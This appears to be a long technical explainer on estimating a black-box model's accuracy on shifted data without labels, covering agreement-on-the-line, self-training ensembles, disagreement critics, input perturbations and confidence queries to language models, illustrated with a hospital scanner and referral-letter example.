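Agreement can be informative even when models share mistakes, if the evaluator can measure how often they do. Suppose the hospital has some older diagnosed scans and trains several neural networks on them to detect the same disease, keeping the 1,000 source scans for testing. On those 1,000 scans, it can measure how often these reference models agree with the detector and with each other, and how often each one is right. It then assumes that agreement and accuracy are related in the same way on the new scanner as on the old one, instead of assuming that the models' errors are independent.

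### Plain agreement

The simplest method estimates two models' accuracy by how often they agree. If the detector and a reference model agree on 85% of the new scans, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

Agreement between models can estimate accuracy well when the data have not shifted. Suppose the same network is trained many times from different random starting points, and on some scans 80% of the resulting networks return one label and 20% the other. Two networks picked at random agree on such a scan with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the majority label is correct on 80% of these scans, a network picked at random is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68. In this example, a label's share of the votes equals its chance of being correct. When this holds for every split of the votes, the collection of networks is calibrated, and agreement equals average accuracy.

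After a shift, the networks may still split their votes as before, even though the majority is right less often. If the majority label is correct on only 60% of those scans, average accuracy on them falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, but agreement is still 0.68. Plain agreement then overestimates accuracy for the same reason that average confidence does.

The argument also requires the two models to come from the same training procedure, but a vendor's detector and a hospital's network do not. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared 468 pairs of models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For most pairs, agreement did not match average accuracy even on the source data. When Li and colleagues tested plain agreement on 18 shifted datasets, its average error was 14.87 points, the largest of the methods they compared.

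### Agreement-on-the-line

A better method uses the change in agreement, not its level. It builds on *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy and found that, for many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. Given this line, one can estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels.

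Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of models in the same way, with source agreement on one axis and target agreement on the other. Wherever the accuracies lay close to a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. An evaluator can therefore fit the agreement line without target labels and use it in place of the accuracy line. The models need not err independently, but their shared mistakes must change in step with their accuracy. Baek and colleagues observed this match between the lines in experiments but do not prove that it must hold.

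The points fit a straight line best after a probit transform. This replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. It is written Φ⁻¹, and its inverse Φ turns the result back into a percentage. The transform sends 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 90% to 1.28. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for almost three times as much as going from 50% to 55%. With slope a and intercept b, the line is

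Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.

When Baek and colleagues added artificial fog to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a model with 90% source accuracy, this line gives 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88, which converts back to about 81%. The true accuracy line had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, and gives about 80%.

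The same calculation for four of their shifts shows how closely the lines match:

| Shift from CIFAR-10, for a model with 90% source accuracy | From the agreement line | From the true accuracy line |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog | 80.9% | 80.0% |
| Artificial snow | 76.3% | 75.4% |
| New photographs, first collection (CIFAR-10.1) | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| New photographs, second collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 80.2% | 75.7% |

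On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line overestimates accuracy by more than four percentage points, and the difference in slope is too large to be due to chance.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues propose two estimators. ALine-S is the calculation above, which puts the model's source accuracy into the agreement line. The model's own predictions on the target data affect the estimate only through a few of the points used to fit that line. If the hospital fitted the line using only its reference models, ALine-S would give the same estimate whatever labels the detector returned for the new scans.

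ALine-D uses those labels directly. For models 1 and 2, let z₁ and z₂ be the probits of their source accuracies, and u₁ and u₂ the unknown probits of their target accuracies. If both models lie on the accuracy line, then averaging their two equations gives

½(u₁ + u₂) = a × ½(z₁ + z₂) + b.

The intercept b also appears in the agreement line, so we can calculate it from this pair's own agreement and substitute it:

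½(u₁ + u₂) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [½(z₁ + z₂) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)].

The evaluator can compute the right-hand side, which we will call the adjusted agreement. Each pair of models gives one such equation. The evaluator needs at least three models, which give three equations with three unknowns, because two models give only one equation with two unknowns. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D estimates the unknowns by least squares.

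Suppose the hospital fits a line with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2 to its reference models. The detector is right on 90% of the source scans, and two of the reference models, A and B, are right on 88% and 85%.

| Pair | Agreement on source scans | Agreement on new scans | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and A | 87% | 75% | 0.766 |
| Detector and B | 85% | 73% | 0.723 |
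| A and B | 90% | 83% | 0.796 |

Adding the detector's two equations and subtracting the third leaves only the detector's unknown: 0.766 + 0.723 − 0.796 = 0.693, or an accuracy of about 76%. ALine-S would give 83%. The estimates differ because the detector agrees with A and B less often than the line predicts. For example, the line predicts that the detector and A agree on 79% of the new scans, but they agree on only 75%. ALine-D lowers the detector's estimate rather than A's or B's because A and B still agree as often as the line predicts.

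Neither method needs anything from the detector except its labels. ALine's formulas contain only accuracies and agreement rates, and the hospital can calculate both by counting labels, although Baek and colleagues describe ALine and the methods they compare it with as "based on the softmax outputs of the model".

### The 2022 results and the built-in check

In 2022, Baek and colleagues tested the estimators on large collections of models, including 467 for CIFAR-10. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The version of average thresholded confidence (ATC) in the last column needs the probability of every class.

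| Target data | ALine-D | ALine-S | Plain agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 5.98 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 5.42 | 4.35 |
| New photographs of ImageNet's classes | 2.06 | 2.08 | 6.70 | 1.14 |
| Satellite photographs (fMoW) | 1.30 | 1.44 | 8.99 | 1.53 |
| Cell images from other laboratory batches (RxRx1) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 8.69 | 2.97 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 5.47 | 8.31 | 6.79 | 11.93 |
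| Wildlife photographs from other cameras (iWildCam) | 4.95 | 6.01 | 7.35 | 12.12 |

On most of these datasets, ALine-D did as well as ATC or better, although it used only labels. Its errors were largest on the tissue slides and wildlife photographs, where accuracy did not follow a line. Even there it beat the other methods, except on the wildlife photographs, where average confidence had a lower error of 4.46 points.

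An evaluator can predict some of these failures, because agreement stops following a line when accuracy does. On the tissue slides, R² was 0.226 for agreement and 0.263 for accuracy, while for fog both were above 0.99. The hospital can compute the R² for agreement from the models' labels on the source scans and the new scans, without any diagnoses for the new scans, and discard the estimate if R² is low.

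A high R² shows that agreement follows a line, but not that accuracy follows the same line. On CIFAR-10.2, R² for agreement was 0.996, yet the accuracy estimates were about four percentage points off. The check also needs more than the three models that ALine-D requires, because three models form only three pairs and so give three data points, while six models give fifteen. It cannot distinguish World A from World B, because the models return the same labels in both.

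Baek and colleagues found that ALine-D performed well with fewer than 15 models when the agreements lay on a line. The models can come from a single training run. The team saved copies of one network every five rounds of training on CIFAR-10, and the agreements between these copies gave a line that matched the accuracy line well. ALine-D then estimated the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of 2.19 points. The hospital could therefore train one network and save it at intervals.

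The type of model does matter. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line generally had a different slope from the accuracy line for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods. The hospital should therefore use neural networks as its reference models, and ask the vendor whether the detector is also a neural network.

### Whether the black box belongs on the evaluator's line

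The checkpoint experiment estimated the accuracy of the checkpoints themselves. A commercial detector differs because its vendor trained it on data the hospital has never seen. If those data included scans from the new scanner model, the detector may lose much less accuracy than the hospital's networks, and ALine-S would then underestimate the detector's accuracy.

According to Baek and colleagues, Miller and colleagues found that, for some shifts, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the source data. But in the main datasets of the 2022 tests, both groups followed the same line.

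ALine-D depends less on a common line. Its equation for a pair remains correct if the detector has its own intercept, as long as the detector's agreement with each reference model shifts by the average of the two models' intercepts. This may partly explain why its error on the tissue slides was nearly three points lower than ALine-S's. But the condition is an assumption, and it may not hold if the detector makes different mistakes from the reference models.

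If the hospital has scans with known diagnoses from a third machine, it can test whether the detector belongs on the line. It would use its own networks to fit the agreement line for that machine, then check whether the line predicts the detector's known accuracy on those scans. An accurate prediction would not guarantee the same for the new scanner, but an inaccurate one would be a strong reason not to use ALine-S.

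### Fine-tuned foundation models

Today the hospital would probably make its reference models by fine-tuning a foundation model (training it a little further on the hospital's own scans) rather than training from scratch. Models fine-tuned from the same base may make the same mistakes on new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines how to make such models differ enough for the method to work.

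The researchers varied one thing at a time between models: the random starting point of the head (the last layer, which turns the base model's features into class scores), the order of the training examples, or the 10% sample of them used for training. Only random heads reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two, the models still agreed on target data even as their accuracy fell, so the agreement line was too close to the line that represents no change between source and target data.

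The table shows ALine-D's errors as percentages of the true score, so a 10% error is 8 points for a model with 80% accuracy.

| What differed between the models | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Order of the training data | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
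| Sample of the training data | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

The photograph results come from training only the head of CLIP, a model that had already learned from images and their captions. Linear heads on CLIP features followed matching lines even with only ten labelled examples per class. So a hospital with few diagnosed scans could still build reference models with little computation.

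Language models built on different bases, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama, fell on the same line after fine-tuning, so ALine may still work when the black box's base is unknown. In vision, however, earlier work found that models trained on different image collections can have the same source accuracy but different target accuracies. Source and target performance were also only weakly correlated across checkpoints of a language model tested without fine-tuning. ALine is therefore not reliable for customers who use a language model through prompts alone.

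These experiments also show that the R² check has to be strict. The researchers excluded datasets with an R² of 0.95 or less from their main comparison and reported them separately. For CIFAR-100 photographs blurred as if through glass, R² was 0.93, which most people would call a good fit, but ALine-D's error was 66% of the true accuracy, compared with 25% for ATC. On the tissue slides, R² was only 0.59, yet ALine-D's error was 10%. A low R² is a reason to distrust the estimate, but it does not show how large the error is.

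### When the trend breaks or reverses

In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, agreement-on-the-line ranked models well on more datasets than any of the other nine methods. Its rank correlation with true performance was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, and 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. But on two medical tasks of the kind the hospital faces, it tended to rank the worse models higher, with correlations of −0.637 on the tissue slides and −0.530 on the hardest patient group in the chest X-rays.

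Yu and colleagues trace many of the failures on such subgroups to spurious correlations, features that often appear with a class in the training data but don't define it. In one portrait dataset, most blond people in the training data were women, so models learned to label blond men as not blond. Models trained on the same data learn the same shortcut, so they may agree on the wrong answer.

In such a group, agreement can rise as accuracy falls. Suppose two models on a two-class task err independently within the group. If each is right on 40% of the group, they agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of it. If each model's accuracy falls to 20%, their agreement rises to 68%. An evaluator without labels might conclude from the higher agreement that the models had improved.

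Target accuracy can also fall as source accuracy rises. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, selected ordinary, correctly labelled photographs on which this happens. For many standard models, an improvement from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10 came with a drop of about 20% on these photographs. Because they were selected for this property, the result does not show how often the reversal occurs in practice. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that errors in the training data can cause a reversal when combined with irrelevant features that the model can use to fit them.

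The usual upward trend may be misleading. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can result from pooling very different examples. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and looked for target examples that the models with the best source accuracy got wrong, separating these from examples that are simply hard to classify. The examples in each group they found had something recognisable in common, and the trend did not hold within these groups. The hospital could therefore get a good estimate for all its patients together and still miss a group for whom the detector fails.

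*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) goes further and argues that benchmarks with a clear upward trend leave out harmful shifts in spurious correlations. If so, ALine's low errors on such benchmarks are weak evidence of how it would perform under those shifts. The hospital should be especially careful if something other than disease distinguished its positive scans in the past, such as a marker that technicians placed only on suspicious cases.

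### Self-training ensembles

Reference models can also be used to look for individual mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, train a group of models, called an ensemble, to disagree with the tested model where it is wrong:

1. Train several models on the labelled source data.
2. Mark every target input on which their majority vote differs from the tested model's label.
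3. Treat the majority vote as the correct label for the marked inputs, and train the models again on the source data and these inputs, giving the latter a small weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. The share of inputs left unmarked is the estimate of accuracy.

Retraining helps because some of the provisional labels are correct. The ensemble learns about the target data from them and can then find mistakes it had missed.

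The estimate equals the true accuracy plus the share of inputs that are mistakes the ensemble missed, minus the share that are correct predictions it marked as mistakes. Suppose the detector is wrong on 900 of the 5,000 new scans, so its true accuracy is 82%. If the ensemble marks 700 of these mistakes and 150 correct predictions, the estimate is 83%, because the 200 mistakes it missed are nearly offset by the 150 correct predictions it marked.

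Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate under three conditions. The ensemble must be right on nearly all the inputs that the tested model gets right. It must keep disagreeing with the tested model on inputs it has already marked. On the remaining mistakes, its members must either be right or disagree with each other. In one test, the models were trained on plain handwritten digits and applied to digits on varied backgrounds. The ensemble's members erred on at most 3.39% of the digits that the tested model got right. On the hard remaining mistakes, pairs of members disagreed at least 26.58% of the time.

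They tried two kinds of ensemble on 59 pairs of source and target datasets. One starts each model from a different random point. The other takes a single trained network, trains it further to represent source and target inputs in similar ways, and uses the copies saved after each round of this training. Average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Average confidence | Random starts | Matched representations |
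|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in different styles | 40.4 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife photographs | 38.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Matching the representations usually helped a lot, but not on the wildlife photographs. Their class proportions differed between source and target, so matching the two sets as a whole could align the wrong classes. Choosing between the two ensembles therefore requires some knowledge of the shift.

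This method needs only predicted labels from the tested model, but its reliance on training data is a problem for the hospital. Chen and colleagues expect the ensemble to be right wherever the tested model is because they assume that the evaluator has that model's training data. A vendor with far more scans than the hospital may have built a detector that is right on 95% of the new ones, while the hospital's ensemble is right on 85%. The two must then disagree on at least 10% of the scans, so the estimate could not exceed 90%. The method is better suited to a company testing a model it trained itself, even if its testers see only the labels.

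### A critic trained to disagree

The hospital may be satisfied with a guarantee that the detector's error is below some limit. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) obtains such a limit by training a second model, the critic, to agree with the detector on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data.

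The disagreement discrepancy is the share of target inputs on which two models disagree, minus the share of source inputs on which they do. We can also calculate it for the tested model and the true labels, as if these came from a perfect model. Disagreement with the true labels is simply error, so

target error = source error + discrepancy with the true labels.

The last term is unknown. But if the critic achieves a discrepancy at least as large, then

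target error ≤ source error + discrepancy with the critic,

apart from an allowance for sampling error. Suppose the critic disagrees with the hospital's detector on 4% of the source scans and 22% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 18 points and the source error was 10%, so the target error is at most 28%, and the accuracy at least 72%.

The bound holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the detector's actual rise in error. In World B the detector's error rises from 10% to 50%, a discrepancy of 40 points. A critic that reached only 18 points would put the limit at 28%, well below the true error. A critic that could represent any function would avoid this, but its bound would be useless. It could identify the scanner each scan came from, then agree with the detector on every old scan and disagree on every new one, giving a discrepancy of 100 points and an error limit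 of 110%.

Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict the critic to simple linear functions of features that the tested model computes. The model's predicted labels are enough to calculate the bound for a given critic, but building this kind of critic also requires those features. The hospital could instead use features from one of its own networks and train the critic on the detector's labels. It would then have to assume that a critic built on those features can reach the true discrepancy, and it can't test this because it has no diagnoses from the new scanner.

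### A foundation model as second judge

A general-purpose model could serve as a judge without any training on the hospital's source data. The label-only version treats the judge's labels as correct and uses the rate at which the detector agrees with them as the accuracy estimate. On scans the judge labels correctly, the two agree exactly when the detector is also correct, so the estimate is off by at most the judge's error rate. A judge that is right on 95% of the new scans would give an estimate within five percentage points of the detector's true accuracy, but the hospital does not know how accurate the judge is on those scans.

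Li and colleagues tested this version as a baseline for FRAP, their 2026 method that combines the probabilities of a foundation model with those of the tested model. The baseline, which uses only the foundation model's labels as the reference, had an average error of 10.32 points with CLIP and 9.21 with SigLIP, a similar model. FRAP's average errors were 6.53 and 7.32, respectively. The label-only baseline did better than plain agreement between models trained on the same source data, which had an average error of 14.87.

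In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the foundation model's output with random probabilities. The average error rose only to 8.10 points, still lower than with CLIP's labels alone. This suggests that much of FRAP's accuracy comes from the tested model's class probabilities and the threshold set on source data, which a customer who receives only labels cannot use.

A foundation model is most useful as a judge when it performs the task well and was trained on different data from the detector. If its training data included images from many machines, it might not mistake the new scanner's specks for lesions. But a model trained mainly on everyday photographs may be poor at recognizing the disease, so the hospital should first test the judge on its 1,000 diagnosed source scans. If the judge is right on only 70% of those, its agreement with the detector on the new scans will reveal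 little about the detector's accuracy.

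## Asking the model again with altered inputs or repeated questions

The label-only methods described so far use one label per scan. The hospital can learn more by submitting several slightly altered copies of each scan. If a small change of contrast flips the label, the detector was probably close to returning the other label, and close decisions are more often wrong. The share of copies that keep their label can thus substitute for the confidence score that the detector doesn't return. A language model often gives different answers to the same question, so the user can also repeat a question unchanged. Another option is to ask the model how sure it is.

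### Vote share in place of confidence

The procedure for a classifier has four steps:

1. Make several altered copies of each input, using changes that should not affect its true class, such as a small rotation.
2. Submit the copies and record the labels.
3. Find the vote share, which is the share of copies that receive the most common label. If seven of ten copies come back "positive", it is 0.7.
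4. Average the vote shares over the whole dataset.

Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) call the result neighbourhood invariance in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*. They called it local manifold smoothness in the paper's first version.

A simple model relates the vote share to confidence. Suppose the detector's logit for its chosen class exceeds the other logit by d, and altering the scan adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to this gap. An altered copy then keeps the original label with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the probit transform. With σ = 1, a gap of 2 gives 98% and a gap of 0.5 gives 69%. The detector's confidences would be 0.88 and 0.62, so both measures put the two scans in the same order.

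The order may not hold between scanners. If images from the new scanner are more sensitive to the alterations, so that σ is 2, the vote share for a gap of 2 falls to 84%, although the detector is as confident as before. The vote share can also rise with no change in confidence, for example if the new scanner smooths its images and small alterations affect them less.

### How closely stability follows accuracy

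Ng and colleagues tested the measure on thousands of models and many pairs of training and test domains, in image classification, sentiment analysis and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared models on the same target data to see whether those with higher average vote shares were also more accurate.

How well vote share tracked accuracy depended heavily on the alterations. With RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotation, shearing and altered contrast, models with higher vote shares were usually more accurate. The relation was much weaker when the alterations erased patches of the image. Erasing a patch may remove the object that determines the class, in which case a good model's prediction should change. A hospital should be wary of erasing or cropping for the same reason, since either could remove a small lesion. The type of model also mattered.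 Ng and colleagues found little or no correlation for small networks on clinical text.

One altered copy of each scan worked nearly as well as many, so the method can use far fewer queries. The evaluator checks whether the copy's label matches the original's. This comparison is weak evidence about any single scan, but the noise averages out over a dataset. For 5,000 scans, the standard error of the share that match is at most 0.7 percentage points.

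Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, studied a related score that also uses one copy at a time. The score is 0 if the original and the copy receive different labels. If the labels match, it is the square root of the product of the two confidences. For example, a scan labelled "positive" with confidence 0.88, whose rotated copy is labelled "positive" with confidence 0.73, scores 0.80. A user who has only labels has no confidences to multiply, so every match scores 1.

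They applied the score to 150 ImageNet models and eight test sets. For rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the score's correlation with accuracy across models was above 0.9 on the main test sets and above 0.88 on two very hard ones, where more than half of the models were right on fewer than 20% of images. They also found that a single model's score rose and fell with its accuracy across test sets. That result is closer to the hospital's problem, which involves one detector and changing data.

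However, the confidences may contribute a good deal to these results. Deng and colleagues argue that measures that check only whether labels match neglect critical information. But they also showed that probabilities alone can fail. A standard distance between the two sets of softmax probabilities, which ignores whether the labels match, correlated strongly with accuracy on only one of four datasets.

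### Turning vote shares into an accuracy

An average vote share has to be converted into an accuracy estimate, because a share of 88% does not mean an accuracy of 88%. Ng and colleagues converted it with a straight line fitted to the accuracies of other models on the same target domain, which can only be calculated with target labels. Anyone who had those labels could measure the tested model's accuracy directly. The fit shows how closely the models follow a straight line, but its error is not the error of a label-free estimate.

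The hospital could fit a line without target labels by degrading its source scans. It would blur them to different extents, then measure the detector's accuracy and average vote share on each version:

| Source scans | Average vote share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 90% |
| Slightly blurred | 90% | 81% |
| Strongly blurred | 84% | 72% |

In this invented example, each one-point drop in vote share corresponds to a 1.5-point drop in accuracy. If the average vote share on the new scanner is 88%, the estimated accuracy is 90 − 1.5 × 8 = 78%. This assumes that the new scanner affects stability and accuracy in the same proportion as blur does. Repeating the test with noise or altered contrast would show whether the proportion is at least similar for different kinds of damage.

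Vote shares can also be used in average thresholded confidence, which sets a threshold on source data so that the share of inputs above it equals the source accuracy. The hospital should count the copies that agree with the label on the original scan, since it wants to estimate whether that label is correct. If the original is "positive" and eight of ten copies are "negative", the most common label has a vote share of 0.8, but the detector's actual answer has a share of only 0.2.

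Suppose the detector is right on 90% of the source scans. On 84% of them all ten copies keep the original label, and on another 8% nine do. Counting only the first group gives 84%, which is too low, and counting both gives 92%, which is too high. Giving the nine-vote scans a weight of three quarters gives exactly 90%. The hospital then applies the same weights to the new scans:

| Copies that keep the label | Source scans | Weight | New scans | Contribution to the estimate |
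|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 84% | 1 | 62% | 62% |
| Nine | 8% | 0.75 | 12% | 9% |
| Eight or fewer | 8% | 0 | 26% | 0% |

The estimated accuracy on the new scanner is 71%. There seems to be no published test of this combination, so the low errors reported for thresholded confidence may not carry over to it.

The alterations have to be strong enough that scans differ in how often they keep their label. If 99% of source scans keep it in all ten copies, each of those scans gets a weight of 90/99, and the estimate can fall only if a smaller share of the new scans do the same. The hospital can adjust the strength on its source scans until the share that keep their label in all ten copies is a little below the detector's accuracy. It must then use the same setting for the new scans.

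In World B, where the new scanner puts lesion-like specks into healthy tissue, none of this would help. A rotated copy contains the same specks, so the detector gives it the same wrong label. Its predictions could be as stable as they were on images from the old scanner, and the threshold rule would estimate accuracy at about 90% when the true accuracy is 50%.

### Which language models still return log-probabilities

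Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to sort referral letters into "urgent" and "routine". Staff have checked the model's answers on 1,000 letters from the hospital's usual clinics, and the model must now sort 5,000 letters from a new region. If the service returned the log-probability of the word it chose, the hospital would have a confidence for each letter and could use the methods described earlier.

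By late 2026, some of the newest models from two large providers no longer returned log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they are still available only with reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Google introduced log-probabilities on its Vertex AI service only in July 2025, but the Gemini 3 models do not offer them. When a user asked whether this was a fault, the reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* was that the service was working as intended.

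If the hospital switches off a model's reasoning to get its log-probabilities, it learns how confident the model is when it answers at once. But the answers the hospital relies on may come after several paragraphs of reasoning, and they can differ from the immediate answers in both accuracy and confidence. The hospital would have to use the model without reasoning in its daily work too, or accept that it is estimating the accuracy of a different system.

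Losing access to log-probabilities matters most when the kind of question changes. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compared the average log-probability of a model's words with predictors trained on labelled examples to recognise questions the model would get right. It found that the log-probabilities did at least as well on familiar questions and much better on unfamiliar ones. The trained predictors had learned which kinds of question were easy in their training data, and those patterns did not hold for unfamiliar questions.

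### Repeating the question

A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so asking again can produce a different answer. For classification, *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes asking the model several times to choose one of the allowed labels and using the spread of its choices to measure confidence.

If the model answers with only a label and no reasoning, repeating the question lets us estimate the missing probability. With k answers, the standard error of the estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/k). If the true probability is 0.88, the standard error is 10 percentage points with ten answers and about 3 with 100. The service's temperature setting works like the T in temperature scaling, so at any setting other than 1 the answers give a rescaled probability.

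When the model reasons first, each answer may follow a different line of argument. Researchers call the agreement among such answers self-consistency. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, measured how well self-consistency predicts accuracy over a whole dataset. They had twelve models answer between 403 and 625 multi-step reasoning questions from each of four datasets, ten times per question at a temperature of 0.7. The self-consistency score was the average agreement between pairs of answers.

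To estimate one model's accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the scores and accuracies of the other eleven:

| Dataset | Correlation of self-consistency with accuracy | Average error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.93 | 2.4 |
| DROP | 0.87 | 4.9 |
| StrategyQA | 0.46 | 5.2 |
| MuSiQue | 0.43 | 5.8 |

This method needs an answer key to grade the other eleven models, which answered the same questions as the model under test, and the hospital has no such key for its 5,000 new letters. Bottman and colleagues describe the method as estimation without labels because it uses no correct answers for the model under test.

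The errors also look better than the correlations justify. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy between models. The average error of 5.8 points on MuSiQue must therefore be low in large part because the models have similar accuracies, so guessing the average accuracy for every model would do nearly as well.

Self-consistency fails when a model is consistently wrong, because its answers then vary as little as when it is consistently right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) covered twelve combinations of model and benchmark and found that agreement was always positively correlated with correctness, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a smaller "nano" model. More capable models were not reliably better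 in this respect.

The hospital could have the same problem if doctors in the new region used "urgent" for cases that must be seen within a day, while the model had learned to use it for anything within two weeks. For letters about cases that can wait more than a day but not more than two weeks, the model might answer "urgent" ten times out of ten and be wrong about every letter. Rewording the request would not help either, unless the new wording mentioned the definition.

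Asking a different question can expose some stable mistakes. Bottman and colleagues propose comparing a model's direct answer with the one it reaches in steps. For example, one query asks who was First Lady when World War 2 ended, and two separate queries ask who was president then and who that person's wife was. If the two final answers differ, at least one is wrong. This check takes three queries per question. Its correlation with accuracy was at least 0.86 on all four datasets, and the average error fell from 4.6 points to 3.0, although the line again came from other models' graded answers. People had written the steps in advance, and a referral letter may be harder to divide into steps.

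A more useful design for the hospital uses other datasets instead of other models. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) relates the distribution of a model's confidences to its accuracy on labelled datasets, then uses that relation to estimate its accuracy on an unlabelled one. The hospital could do the same with vote shares in place of confidences if it had graded letters from several regions. It would need to keep the prompt fixed, because changing the wording or examples can change a language model's accuracy.

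### Asking the model how sure it is

Another option, which takes less computation, is to prompt the model for a confidence score. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* includes a version for class labels. The user gives the model the text and one possible label, asks for the chance from 0 to 100 that the label is correct, and averages the scores over several runs.

Stated confidences often separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) measures this separation by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot invented facts, directly asking two small Llama models for their confidence gave 0.57 and 0.50. Asking them to reason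 first, or to rate several possible answers, did not improve these results.

Results on whole datasets are no more encouraging. Bottman and colleagues tested a measure similar to stated confidence, the probability that the model replies "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. This probability did not correlate significantly with accuracy across models on any of their four datasets.

The hospital could still try stated confidences on its 1,000 checked letters. Their average doesn't have to match the model's accuracy on those letters, because the threshold method uses only the order of the confidences. But if the stated confidence is 95 for nearly every letter, no threshold will be useful.

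### Follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues ask the model about 50 questions after each answer, such as whether it can explain the answer or thinks the answer is correct, and record the probability of "yes" for each one. A linear model, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, uses these probabilities to predict whether a new answer is correct. Some of the questions may mean little individually, but the linear model can learn which replies tend to accompany mistakes.

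The areas under the curve show large gains on some tasks and none on others:

| Task and model | Agreement among ten answers | One question about confidence | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions), Llama 3 70B | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions), GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD), GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
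| School mathematics (GSM8K), GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The excellent results on factual questions are for Llama, whose weights are public. For the closed GPT model, simply repeating the question did slightly better on two of the three tasks. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the hospital would have to test the method on the model it uses.

If a service returns no probabilities, the user can ask each follow-up question several times and count the replies. Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5 and lost less than two points of area under the curve (on a scale of 100). They also prove that the error in the predictor's weights shrinks at the rate

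1/√n + √n/k,

where n is the number of labelled examples and k the number of replies sampled per question. The second term vanishes only if k grows faster than √n, so a hospital that collects more labelled letters should also sample more replies for each.

The area under the curve measures how well the predictor ranks individual answers, not how many of them are right. The hospital could estimate accuracy on the new letters by averaging the predicted probabilities, but that would require the predictor to stay calibrated on letters from the new region. Sam and colleagues show that their predictors are generally better calibrated than the model's own answer probabilities, but they don't report the error in estimated accuracy for a whole shifted dataset.

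They did test whether the ranking holds up on a different dataset. For Llama 3 70B on Natural Questions, the area under the curve was 0.95 with a predictor trained on the same task and 0.90 with one trained on SQuAD. On SQuAD, it was 0.89 with a predictor trained on the same task and 0.79 with one trained on Natural Questions. These drops are smaller than *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* would suggest for trained predictors, perhaps because the follow-up replies depend less on the topic of the question. However, both tasks require short factual answers, and a predictor trained on them might do worse on referral letters.

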